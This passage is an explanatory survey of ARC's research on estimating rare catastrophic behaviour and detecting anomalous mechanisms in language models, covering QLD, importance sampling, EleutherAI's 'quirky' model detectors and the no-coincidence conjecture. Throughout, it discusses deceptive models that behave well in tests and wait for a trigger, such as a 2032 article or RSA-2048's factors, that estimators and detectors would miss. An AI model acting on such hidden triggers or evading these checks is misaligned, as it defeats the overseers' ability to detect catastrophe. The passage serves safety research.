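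How much QLD helps depends on how much each of the two parts contributes to the target. If they contribute equally, detecting an event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 32,000 samples. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, it takes about 100,000. If the event depends on one part alone, QLD has no advantage and needs a billion samples.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, which is 0 for an exact estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

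| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, combinations of tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best overall, and QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model on Spanish text. None of the methods was very accurate. Even the lowest average loss in the table, 1.37, corresponds to an estimate about ten times too high or four times too low.

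Giving QLD more samples lowered its loss, but the loss leveled off above those of the importance sampling methods, so the independence assumption itself was the problem. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is standard normal, *x*² is uncorrelated with *x* even though *x* determines it completely.

QLD is only loosely a heuristic explanation. It uses the presumption of independence once, at the last layer, and learns everything about the earlier layers from recorded activations. It wouldn't count as mechanistic under ARC's later rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Importance sampling outperformed QLD, but this isn't evidence about whether it would also outperform a mechanistic heuristic explanation.

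Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD for two reasons. First, searching for bad inputs can be hopeless, as it is when looking for an input that makes SHA-256 produce a chosen output. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same argument about AI systems, which have too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Second, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. An estimator that doesn't need to find those inputs could make a new kind of training possible.

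### Later work on the same problem

The 2024 ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero, for which their loss is infinite. They adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other targets whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and used it to score the unadjusted estimates on the same models and distributions.

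The experiments also tested a new method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, is about as rare as thirty coin flips all landing heads. The method draws artificial activations from a distribution fitted to recorded ones and keeps those for which the target token comes closest to being the model's output. It then copies the activations it kept, changes the copies slightly, and repeats the process until the model outputs the target. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

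When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets.

A score in bits would have the opposite bias. Over enough runs that one event is expected, an estimate ten times too high adds about 9.7 bits of surprise, while one ten times too low adds only about 2. Choosing estimators by total surprise would therefore penalize underestimates of a catastrophe's probability much less than overestimates, even though underestimates are worse for most safety purposes.

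The new method comes no closer to explaining the network. It relies on a distribution fitted to samples, treats the coordinates of that distribution as independent, and may count activations that no text could produce. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest targets, because an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48% of its value.

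Other researchers have used sampling methods to study larger questions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model queried billions of times a day will show even its rarest behavior. Their method, as Parulekar and Liu describe it, fixes a prompt and estimates how often repeated answers to it are harmful. It uses importance sampling, shifting the model's activations to make harmful answers common and then correcting for the shift. ARC itself returned to networks with random weights.

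### When the estimate is smaller than its error

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who imagined the nanobot battle, thinks the larger plan is probably hopeless. In an example from his post *Low Probability Estimation*, a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² that a prompt has all three. If the same two prompts have all three properties, the true probability is 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from what people write, so studying the model may not reveal it.

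A correlation inside the model can cause the same error. Suppose the model waiting for 2032 makes ten checks, each of which passes on one article in 100. Treating the checks as independent gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ that all ten pass. But if one article in 10,000 is convincing enough to pass all ten, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴. The estimator has to account for this common cause.

Even a nearly perfect estimator could miss a carefully chosen trigger. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution that testers can write down gives the correct factors a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Suppose that accidents set off the detector once in a trillion inputs, and that the estimator gets this rate right to within 1%. Its error is then about 10⁻¹⁴, so the estimate would look the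 same with or without the trigger. Training the model to lower the estimate wouldn't remove the trigger either, because its signal would be lost in the noise. Wu and Hilton suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that a model couldn't cause one by accident, which would reduce the noise but is very unlikely to bring it down to 10⁻³⁰⁰.

According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this problem and expects to need a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation, but he knows of no proposed solution. Hilton suggests a partial answer: define the distribution without being able to sample from it. Testers could ask about "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" without finding one, and could likewise ask how the model behaves on prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048. The trigger's probability would no longer be tiny under that distribution, but testers would have to guess what kind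 of trigger to ask about.

ARC's more general reply, which it also gives about explanations by goals, is that it only needs to know as much as the model does. A model waiting for a signal must have some idea of how likely the signal is, or it would have no reason to wait. Matolcsi thinks that if this standard means extracting a probability the model uses in its planning, then it is just the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and estimates over a whole distribution wouldn't help.

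### Detecting a planted second mechanism

Most of the available experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection come from EleutherAI, a research group that deliberately gave models a second mechanism and then tried to detect when they used it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, capital cities, text sentiment and other subjects. Each prompt included a name, and the models learned to answer correctly for one group of names and to follow a fixed but faulty rule for the other.

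The detectors first received the model's activations on trusted examples, which were easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to identify which harder questions with new names would make the model use the faulty rule. The simplest detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations are from their average on the trusted examples, relative to how much they usually vary in each direction.

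That distance is a kind of surprise score, because if the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, the surprise of a new one rises with the square of its distance from the average. But as in ordinary anomaly detection, the distance measures how surprising activations are under a distribution fitted to samples, whereas ARC's score measures how surprising a behavior is given an explanation.

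EleutherAI's other detectors came closer to Christiano's idea. They estimated how much replacing each attention component's output with, for example, its average would change the network's answer, then checked these effects for unusual patterns. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

The best detector had an advantage over the others because it also used the test prompts, without labels showing which were anomalous. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Detectors that used only trusted examples did modestly worse, but they are the relevant ones if the first anomaly could be catastrophic.

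These scores make the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. If a detector's scores for normal and anomalous prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 catches about 43% of anomalies when its threshold is set to flag 1% of normal prompts, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 catches about 12%.

On Llama, every average score outside arithmetic was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. In some of these tasks Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor on questions about population and sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI also tried describing Llama's activations in two more elaborate ways, including with a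 sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. Neither did better overall than the simple distance.

On questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, the best detector still had an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral. This is the kind of case ARC wants to detect, in which the output is the same and only the cause differs. However, the detector may have been responding to the type of name rather than the rule the model used. Detectors usually scored higher in an earlier version of the test with only two names, which suggests that they had relied on the names.

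A detector's success depended mostly on how far apart the two kinds of prompts were in the model's activations, whichever method it used. All of the detectors would probably miss a second mechanism that barely changed the activations. Johnston and colleagues also adapted a probe from research on models with hidden triggers, but it did substantially worse on their models than the original had in that research.

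An earlier benchmark by Roger and colleagues, from 2023, resembles the diamond problem more closely. It pairs stories with measurements of what happened in them, some of which are false. Researchers get a trusted set of cases in which the measurements are correct, and have to train a classifier to find false measurements in other cases. Here too the score is an AUROC, and the classifier doesn't have to use an explanation of the model.

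None of EleutherAI's detectors checked new outputs against an explanation of the model's normal behavior, which is the central step in Christiano's proposal. Their failures are therefore weak evidence against the proposal, but they suggest that crude substitutes for an explanation won't be enough. EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority, but says it may return to it if it finds a compelling and significantly new approach.

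## Which facts about a model need an explanation

A detector that flags abnormal outputs needs an explanation of the model's normal behavior, and every explanation takes some facts as given. In Hilton's circuit, these were the types of the gates and the positions of the NOTs. A language model has also learned a huge number of facts from its training data, and many of them have no deeper explanation inside the model. ARC recommends David Matolcsi's posts on the obstacles in its plan, and he calls these unexplained facts his biggest fear about finding heuristic explanations. When he worked at ARC, the group often postponed its hardest questions until someone had dealt with such facts. He came to think that ARC's project was most likely to fail on this problem.

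An **empirical regularity** is a fact that a model learned from data and that nothing else inside the model explains. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name won the 2008 presidential election. The election had political and economic causes, but those are outside the model, which contains only the result.

Surprise accounting is easy to apply to the example. Suppose the model chooses among 50,000 tokens and each name is a single token. Naming the pair takes about 31 bits. If "Barack" appears 1,000 times in a sample of text and "Obama" follows every time, assuming the pair as a fact removes about 15,600 bits of surprise.

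Suppose a model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. If that also counts as an empirical regularity, one sentence explains the thousand clean safety tests. Stating that sentence takes perhaps a few dozen bits and removes 1,000 bits of surprise, so the explanation scores very well, even though it fits a strategic model as well as a benign one. Both the name and the good behavior came from training, so ARC needs some other principle that lets an explanation assume the name but not the good behavior.

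### A search with a limited budget

According to Matolcsi, ARC's plan in 2025 had no sharp line between facts that need an explanation and facts that don't. A loss function would measure how important each thing was to explain. An automatic search would then build the explanation piece by piece, starting with the easiest and most important pieces, until it reached its compute limit. That limit would be a fixed percentage of the compute used to train the model, small enough for a developer to accept. ARC hoped that by then the search would have explained every part of the model that could hide deception. **Capacity allocation** is the problem of making the search use its limited compute on the right things.

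Matolcsi uses gravity to illustrate how this could go wrong. Suppose a model has learned and uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from one law is better than one that lists them separately. An apple accelerates toward the Earth at 9.8 meters per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center, so Newton's law correctly implies that its acceleration is about 60² = 3,600 times smaller, or 0.0027 meters per second squared. Surprise accounting also favors the explanation that uses one law, since derived facts add no bits, even though the model hasn't learned that law.

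A search that follows this reward would be doing physics that the model never did. That could take any amount of compute, and the search might use up its budget before it found the reason for the model's good behavior. That reason could also save fewer bits than the physics. In the earlier example of a model whose test detector produced good behavior on 1% of prompts, describing the detector added 30 bits and removed only 14.5, and a law that covers apples, tides and planets could easily save more.

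The search would therefore need a language in which "Obama" after "Barack" works like an axiom, while "the model behaves nicely in tests" breaks easily into smaller claims. For a strategic model, those claims might be that it seeks power and that looking nice in tests helps it get power. This breakdown would also have to improve the score. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for constructing such a language and doubted that one was possible.

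Limiting the search to the model's own thinking and ignoring its knowledge of the world probably wouldn't help. The two may be hard to separate. Some of the model's knowledge of the world also matters for safety, such as the probability it assigns to a signal to start a coup appearing after deployment. And the model's thinking probably has many quirks that the model can't explain either, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology. The search could use up all its resources on these quirks.

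ARC also considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search. The researchers would attach a slow but trusted detector to the model, treat the two as one network, and explain why that network so rarely reports a catastrophe. By working back from the detector, the search would find the parts of the model that matter for safety and skip the rest. But ARC had no method for working back through the detector. The detector might also be a weaker, trusted model that reasons about each action for a very long time by discussing it with copies of itself, and Matolcsi points out that the plan tacitly assumes it would remain trustworthy throughout.

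### "As much as the model knows"

A model's success often depends on things outside it. Suppose a model solves math problems by writing code that is correct 95% of the time. Whether it gets the right answers also depends on the Python interpreter that runs the code. An estimator that treated the interpreter's output as noise would put the success rate near zero. If the model uses a search engine, its success depends on what is on the internet, and if it works with people, its success depends on how they behave. The weights contain information about these things only to the extent that the model has learned it.

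ARC concluded that an explanation needs to include only the information about the outside world that the model's computation uses. That standard would also keep the search for an explanation from rediscovering gravity. But Matolcsi never understood how it fits with ARC's other aim, which is to explain what really happens. Suppose the interpreter has a bug that the model has no information about. The model's success rate might then be zero, even though the information it uses implies 95%. An explanation limited to that information would explain why the model's computation predicts success, and ARC agreed that this was the wrong thing to explain.

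He also worries that the standard treats the AI too much like a person. It isn't clear that a model has beliefs about why it acts as it does. For the networks that find the second-largest number in a list, asking what the network understands makes no sense.

The search also has to start before anyone knows which behavior will matter. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and only later train it to do particular tasks. ARC wanted to build the explanation alongside the model, so it would first need to explain why the model predicts text well. That explanation would have to be general enough to turn into an explanation of any later behavior, such as why a diamond appears safe on camera. Matolcsi thinks this is possible in theory but daunting. If a developer only kept adapting a base model from years earlier, ARC would have missed the initial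 training it needed to watch. He thought ARC accepted that this could defeat its plans, and that it might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

### Copying the way training allocates capacity

In an early reply to Matolcsi, a commenter who defended the plan started from the fact that training already solves a capacity allocation problem. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and the network ends up memorizing some facts and deriving others without anyone having to decide which. Before language models worked, someone could have objected that a network doesn't have room to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and asked how it would learn to compress these facts into a general idea but simply memorize "Obama" after "Barack".

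The commenter hopes for a loss function on explanations that would treat a fact, such as "Obama" following "Barack", as an axiom only to the extent that training did. This loss function would reveal deception, because a deceptive model behaves well as the result of a calculation about its goals. Training didn't build in "the model deceives people" as a basic fact, so a loss function that mirrored training wouldn't treat it as one either.

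Matolcsi wasn't convinced. He thinks of deep learning as roughly a preference for simple models, updated on evidence, and he isn't very surprised that this allocates capacity well. But a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming, since a scheming model can be simple and perform well. Searching for explanations is harder than training because the search must reliably explain scheming, even though this makes the account of the model's performance neither better nor simpler, while leaving out all the other facts that don't matter for performance. He couldn't see what sort of preference would do both.

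A loss function that mirrors training too closely would, like training, fail to distinguish models that differ only internally. The reply is more convincing if the explanation has to account for the model's weights as well as its outputs, because the mechanism for a deceptive calculation must be in the weights. ARC later moved toward this position.

### Explain the computation and assume only facts about data

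In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC, almost certainly its executive director, Christiano, posted a much bolder answer. *Returning to ARC* makes the same distinction between learning about the environment and testing computational machinery, in nearly the same words.

The returning researcher concedes that ARC's 2025 view was worrying. ARC then expected to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If an explanation can assume the value of a queen, it is hard to say why it can't also assume that the model tells the truth. ARC now holds that in a purely computational system, everything needs an explanation. The rules of chess and the programs playing the game determine how much less often a model wins without its queen. Given a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to deduce that difference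 more accurately than someone who measures it by playing a set of games.

On this view, empirical regularities arise only when the inputs come from an unknown source. ARC gives the example of how often people ask a chatbot for homework help versus relationship advice. Nobody can deduce these frequencies from a network, so they can only be learned from samples.

The "Obama" example combines two facts, one about data and one about GPT-2's weights. An explanation may assume that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in text, but the estimator has to derive from the weights that GPT-2 outputs "Obama" after "Barack". Together, these facts imply that the model predicts this token well. The same division applies to good behavior. An explanation may assume that people often make polite requests, but it has to derive from the weights how the model responds to them.

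Someone could still try to assume a model's good behavior by treating it as a fact about the data. The assumption would have to be that inputs are drawn at random and redrawn whenever this particular model would misbehave on them. Stating that hypothesis requires describing the model, which takes trillions of bits for a trillion weights, compared with 31 for the pair of names. The returning researcher argues that no Bayesian or machine learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. A preference for simple facts about the data therefore excludes it, so ARC doesn't need a separate rule for which assumptions are acceptable. ARC hopes to derive the model's performance from the very large collection of remaining small facts, like the pair of names.

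Some behavior has no explanation simpler than a list of the outputs, as with a table of random answers. But a model dangerous enough to worry about does a lot of internal computation, including planning, remembering and drawing inferences. ARC thinks such a model's behavior follows from that computation together with a much smaller set of facts about its inputs.

The new position also changes what the explanation and the estimator each do. As in the matching sampling principle, a single explanation π, about as long as the model's list of weights, describes the structure the model learned, and the estimator computes more of the accidental details as its compute grows. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself.

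Since π describes the model and isn't tailored to particular questions, nobody has to decide in advance which behaviors matter. That would remove the worry about pre-training, though ARC would still have to observe it as it happens. The gravity example is no longer a problem either. The explanation can be as long as the model, so it has room to list the apples and the Moon separately, as the model does, and finding it doesn't require discovering Newton's law.

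When a model uses an outside tool like a calculator, ARC wants to explain the model's actual success, so the explanation has to include facts about the environment, such as that the calculator gives accurate results. ARC would learn these facts from data with ordinary machine learning. The proposal is to learn whichever facts are needed to predict the model's loss. The model learned about the world only by lowering that loss, so ARC expects to capture at least everything the model could have learned.

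This gives "as much as the model knows" a meaning that doesn't depend on the model having beliefs. ARC's goal is to add each new fact to the estimator's advice when the model learns it. Suppose a model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If it later proposes using the chemical, the estimated chance of catastrophe should rise, even if no human knows about the danger. ARC thinks that, for cryptographic reasons, extracting all such facts from a finished network is infeasible, which is another reason to track the model during training.

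### What the new position leaves open

The 2026 answer makes ARC's claims easier to test. Matolcsi had worried that small networks with purely mathematical tasks would let ARC avoid the problem he cared about most, but under the new position these networks test the central claim. The 432-weight network in AlgZoo takes random numbers from a known distribution as input, so its behavior depends on no facts about the world, and ARC can't blame empirical regularities for its failure to explain the network. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks on different tasks of this kind, but ARC does not have such a method yet.

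These changes make the goal much larger. In 2025, a search could in principle leave most of a model unexplained, as long as it covered the parts that might hide deception. Now it has to capture everything the model learned. Matolcsi objected that nothing would direct the search toward scheming, but this is no longer a problem if the search can feasibly cover all the learned structure. The returning researcher acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps.

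The argument that good behavior is too complicated to assume also has a gap. Describing the model from scratch takes trillions of bits, but the estimator already has the weights, so it can specify "inputs on which this network behaves nicely" in a few words. The argument therefore seems to need a rule that whatever learns about the inputs can't refer to the network under study. That rule is reasonable when the inputs are newspaper articles, which don't depend on the model. It is harder to apply when a model works as an agent for hours, because much of what it reads late in the task results from what it did earlier.

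Tools raise the same problem. A Python interpreter and a program that the model wrote yesterday are both computations outside the model. ARC allows sampling of the environment because training didn't shape it to look good to overseers. That reason covers the interpreter but not the model's own program, which could pass every test its author expected. ARC notes one exception to its rule, data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. The returning researcher says there is still work to do in separating learning about data from testing machinery, but considers the conceptual line pretty clear. Software that an AI wrote for itself is probably the hardest case.

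Another way to deal with unknown inputs is to replace them with the outputs of a generator network that turns random numbers into realistic prompts. A second network could then classify each of the model's responses as catastrophic or not. How often it classifies a response as catastrophic would be a purely mathematical question, requiring no assumptions about the world.

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher said the three objections that worried them most were empirical regularities, false alarms, and rare events that get lost in the noise. The researcher at first hoped that a formal theory of heuristic arguments, convincingly applied to neural networks, would be useful even without a solution to the problem of empirical regularities. After talking with others, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid this problem, because any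 model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception they could think of was this setup with a formal generator and judge, which they didn't find especially compelling.

One of their reasons was that the model under study has still learned from real data. The explanation would have to cover only the parts of the model that matter for the judge's verdict, and choosing those parts is again capacity allocation. They also weren't sure anyone could explain even a purely formal event without using empirical regularities. An estimate for generated prompts is also less useful than an estimate for real ones.

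The generator is itself a network trained on real text, so explaining the model's behavior on the generator's prompts means explaining the generator too. A participant in the discussion suggested that this might take little extra work if developers are training a generator anyway and explaining a network adds only a little to the work of training it. The reply was that this only moves the problem to another network, since at some point a network has to learn from real data and someone has to explain what it does there.

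ARC's 2026 plan keeps a version of the generator but now uses it as a hypothesis about the world. ARC suggests starting with a broad family of possible input distributions, such as those that a certain kind of image- or text-generating network could produce with random weights, and using real samples to narrow it down. The estimator then calculates what the model would do if the hypothesis were true. ARC has worked out only very simple cases, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean.

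In replies to comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that nobody can describe the real world formally without machine learning, and that the learned hypotheses have to generalize well. He considers this safer than relying on an agent to generalize well, because ARC's method should still work if training produces agents that do whatever gets a high score. But a hypothesis learned from articles written before 2032 might describe articles written in 2032 poorly. The estimate would then be wrong about the cases that matter most, even if the analysis of the model was perfect.

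None of this has been tried, and the returning researcher says it isn't ARC's main focus. ARC expects to be able to test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. In an earlier post, ARC worried that its plan might only move the hard part of the problem from one step to another without solving it. The returning researcher denies this and thinks ARC is working on the hard part now. The researcher expects that if ARC fails to handle real data, it will also have failed to explain networks in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter. Matolcsi had predicted nearly the reverse, that the project was most likely to fail at explaining empirical regularities. He replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it.

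## Whether good explanations exist and can be found

ARC's hope of explaining everything in a purely computational system depends on two bets, which Christiano sets out in *Returning to ARC*. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks this bet is much riskier and puts its odds below 50-50.

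An explanation can exist even if nobody can find it. If you multiply two large primes, the product has exactly two prime factors. The two factors are a short explanation of this fact, and anyone can check it by multiplying them. But someone who starts with only the product, as with RSA-2048, may never find them.

### Coincidences in mathematics

The belief that good explanations exist comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposes that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls this the **no-coincidence principle** and illustrates it with the digits of π. Among the first million digits, 3 appears 100,229 times, almost exactly a tenth of the time. If it had appeared 110,000 times, the excess would be 33 times the typical random deviation, and mathematicians would expect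 to find a reason.

The no-coincidence principle differs from induction, which assumes that a pattern will continue. If 11% of the first million digits of a number were 3s, induction would predict about 11% in the second million. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the 11% has a reason, which might not apply to later digits.

Chebyshev's bias is an example with a known reason. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below one million, 39,175 primes leave 1 and 39,322 leave 3, and the primes that leave 3 are ahead at most other stopping points too. This happens because the square of an odd prime always leaves 1. The count that should split evenly includes these squares at half weight, so the primes that leave 1 have to be slightly rarer to compensate. There are 167 such squares below one million, which accounts for about 84 of the lead of 147. The rest is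 fluctuation. Mathematicians find this explanation convincing, but they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which are unproved.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic explanation about as simple as the statement. He has doubts about a few of them, including the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6 and Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares.

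He is most worried about the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians expect one to exist for every size divisible by 4, and they have constructed one for every such size below 668. But treating pairs of rows as independent suggests that large ones shouldn't exist. In a random 20-by-20 grid, each of the 190 pairs of rows meets the condition with probability 0.176, so the expected number of Hadamard matrices is about 10⁻²³. A correction for odd and even counts, like the one for twin primes, raises this estimate above one, but the corrected estimate is far below one again from size 44 upward. The known large examples come from algebraic constructions, which are not known to cover every multiple of 4.

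ARC's researchers found no simple reason why there should always be a Hadamard matrix. Matolcsi concludes that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. He considers this an awkward basis for an AI safety plan.

Another objection is that most mathematical facts are true for no reason. A small program might stop after exactly 100 steps, for example, and the only way to explain this would be to run it. Hilton replies that a fact needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to be luck, given how many statements one could have made. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and there is no need to look for reasons. But if it takes *n* bits to state a coincidence whose probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ, luck is a poor explanation. Hilton's stopping rule for explanations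 makes the same comparison between surprise and selection.

Hilton's reply covers the short programs, but it doesn't show that every coincidence this unlikely has a manageably short explanation. One commenter argued that any formal system of heuristic arguments, like any formal system of proof, will leave some true statements with no short argument. The successes in mathematics may also be unrepresentative, because mathematicians tend to study questions that seem to have satisfying answers, while gradient descent doesn't select for behavior that has a satisfying explanation.

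### A conjecture about random circuits

To make the disagreement more precise, ARC formulated a version of the principle for circuits in 2023 and published it in 2025. A reversible circuit is one that never sends two different inputs to the same output. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, and let P(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The **computational no-coincidence conjecture** is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that receives *C* and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the size of its input), and behaves as follows:

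- For every *C* that has property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, such that V(*C*, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such π exists.

For example, a random circuit can have *n*² layers of *n* gates each, with the wires shuffled at random between layers. Each gate is chosen uniformly at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions from three bits to three bits.

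Property P is very unlikely to hold by chance when *n* is large. For example, when *n* = 20, there are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of their outputs ends in 20 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁰, so about a million of them should. The probability that none do is about e⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶, or 1.5 million bits of surprise. A circuit of this size takes at most about 231,000 bits to describe, so we shouldn't expect even one of all the possible circuits of this size to have the property by luck.

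Some circuits do have property P, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because any input ending in 20 zeros becomes an output ending in 20 ones. The structure is obvious in this case, and the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short advice string can convey.

V has to reject most random circuits, because otherwise a V that accepted everything would trivially satisfy the conjecture without any advice. ARC's first attempt failed for a similar reason. It used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, like the Boolean circuit in Hilton's example. A verifier could run such a circuit on a few inputs and accept if it always got 1, again without any advice. Many kinds of random circuits also output the same value on every input, so there was often no coincidence to explain. The newer property avoids both problems. In a random circuit,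 only about one input in 2ⁿ would violate it, so sampling is impractical for large *n*, and deep random reversible circuits seem to behave like random shuffles.

The 99% figure allows V to make some errors. Anyone can show that a circuit lacks property P by giving an input that violates it. If V rejected every circuit without P, anyone could also show, with a short string, that no such input exists. For a problem as hard as this one, that would imply NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

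With the 99% condition, V only has to detect structure that could plausibly produce the property. Consider a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. Ignoring the first *n* bits, 2ⁿ inputs end in *n* zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an output that does too. The expected number of violations is one, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property and may have no way to tell them from the rest, so it will probably also accept the other 63%. The 99% condition allows this because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged. V is therefore closer to a heuristic estimator than to a proof checker.

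### Attempts to test the conjecture

Before trying circuits, ARC proved a similar statement about graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. An algorithm given a short advice string can detect the excess faster than by counting the triangles. Others extended the proof to larger polygons and to permanents. But ARC decided that these problems were too simple to be good tests of the principle.

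ARC also sampled small reversible circuits at random from those with property P. According to a reply in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the structure responsible for P was immediately visible in each. The open question is whether this is still true of large circuits, where the reason could be much better hidden.

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona proved that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself in which the verifier V makes fewer mistakes. A false positive is a circuit that V accepts even though it lacks property P. De Bona's method converts any circuit *C* into a second circuit that has property P unless *C* is a false positive, and it accepts *C* only if V accepts both circuits. It therefore still accepts every circuit with the property, and it eliminates a false positive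 whenever V rejects the second circuit. The extra assumption is that V rejects the second circuit for at least some fixed share of the false positives. If the share is 10%, 22 rounds reduce the false positives from 1% of circuits to 0.1%. But the verifier slows down with each round, and its running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

De Bona thinks this result should make the original conjecture somewhat less believable, because the conjecture is now known to imply more, and he is inclined to think it is false. Many theoretical computer scientists also doubt it. But refuting it would prove that NP and coNP are different, and therefore that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC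 hopes instead to find a particular V that seems to work.

Similar tests might be possible with neural networks. In wide networks with random weights, outputs for different inputs are nearly independent if the activation function averages zero over a standard normal input. Tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU after subtracting its average, 0.399. A network of this kind with some very unlikely property would raise the same question as a circuit with property P.

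Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees less than the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs. It allows an explanation as long as the cube of the circuit's size, which would be 10³⁶ numbers for a model with a trillion weights. ARC believes that a length nearly proportional to the circuit's size is enough, but this is a stronger claim. V might also use the advice for something other than describing structure, and the conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the advice. ARC hasn't worked directly on the conjecture for some time, but would consider changing direction if it turned out to be false for a reason that mattered.

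### Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle has the same limitation, because it requires that a suitable explanation exists but not that anyone can find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore has another version, which it calls "train and explain".

Training can be treated as an algorithm T that turns a random seed *s* into weights T(*s*), where the seed determines the initial weights and the random choices of training data. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(*s*) in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator must still be mechanistic. Given the weights, the explanation and a context, it must match random sampling at every tolerance, on average over seeds and contexts.

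Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training, which could make an explanation much easier to find. Suppose T uses its seed to choose two large primes and outputs their product. E can choose the same primes and output them as the explanation, taking no longer than T did. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it. ARC hopes to avoid this kind of cryptographic obstacle by tracking a model during training.

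If E takes as long as T, the developer pays about twice as much for training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. Averaging over seeds makes the conjecture easier to satisfy, but the explanation could be bad for a few unlucky training runs. Because each T has its own E, the conjecture doesn't provide a general method for finding explanations, and someone still has to design E for the training procedure a developer uses.

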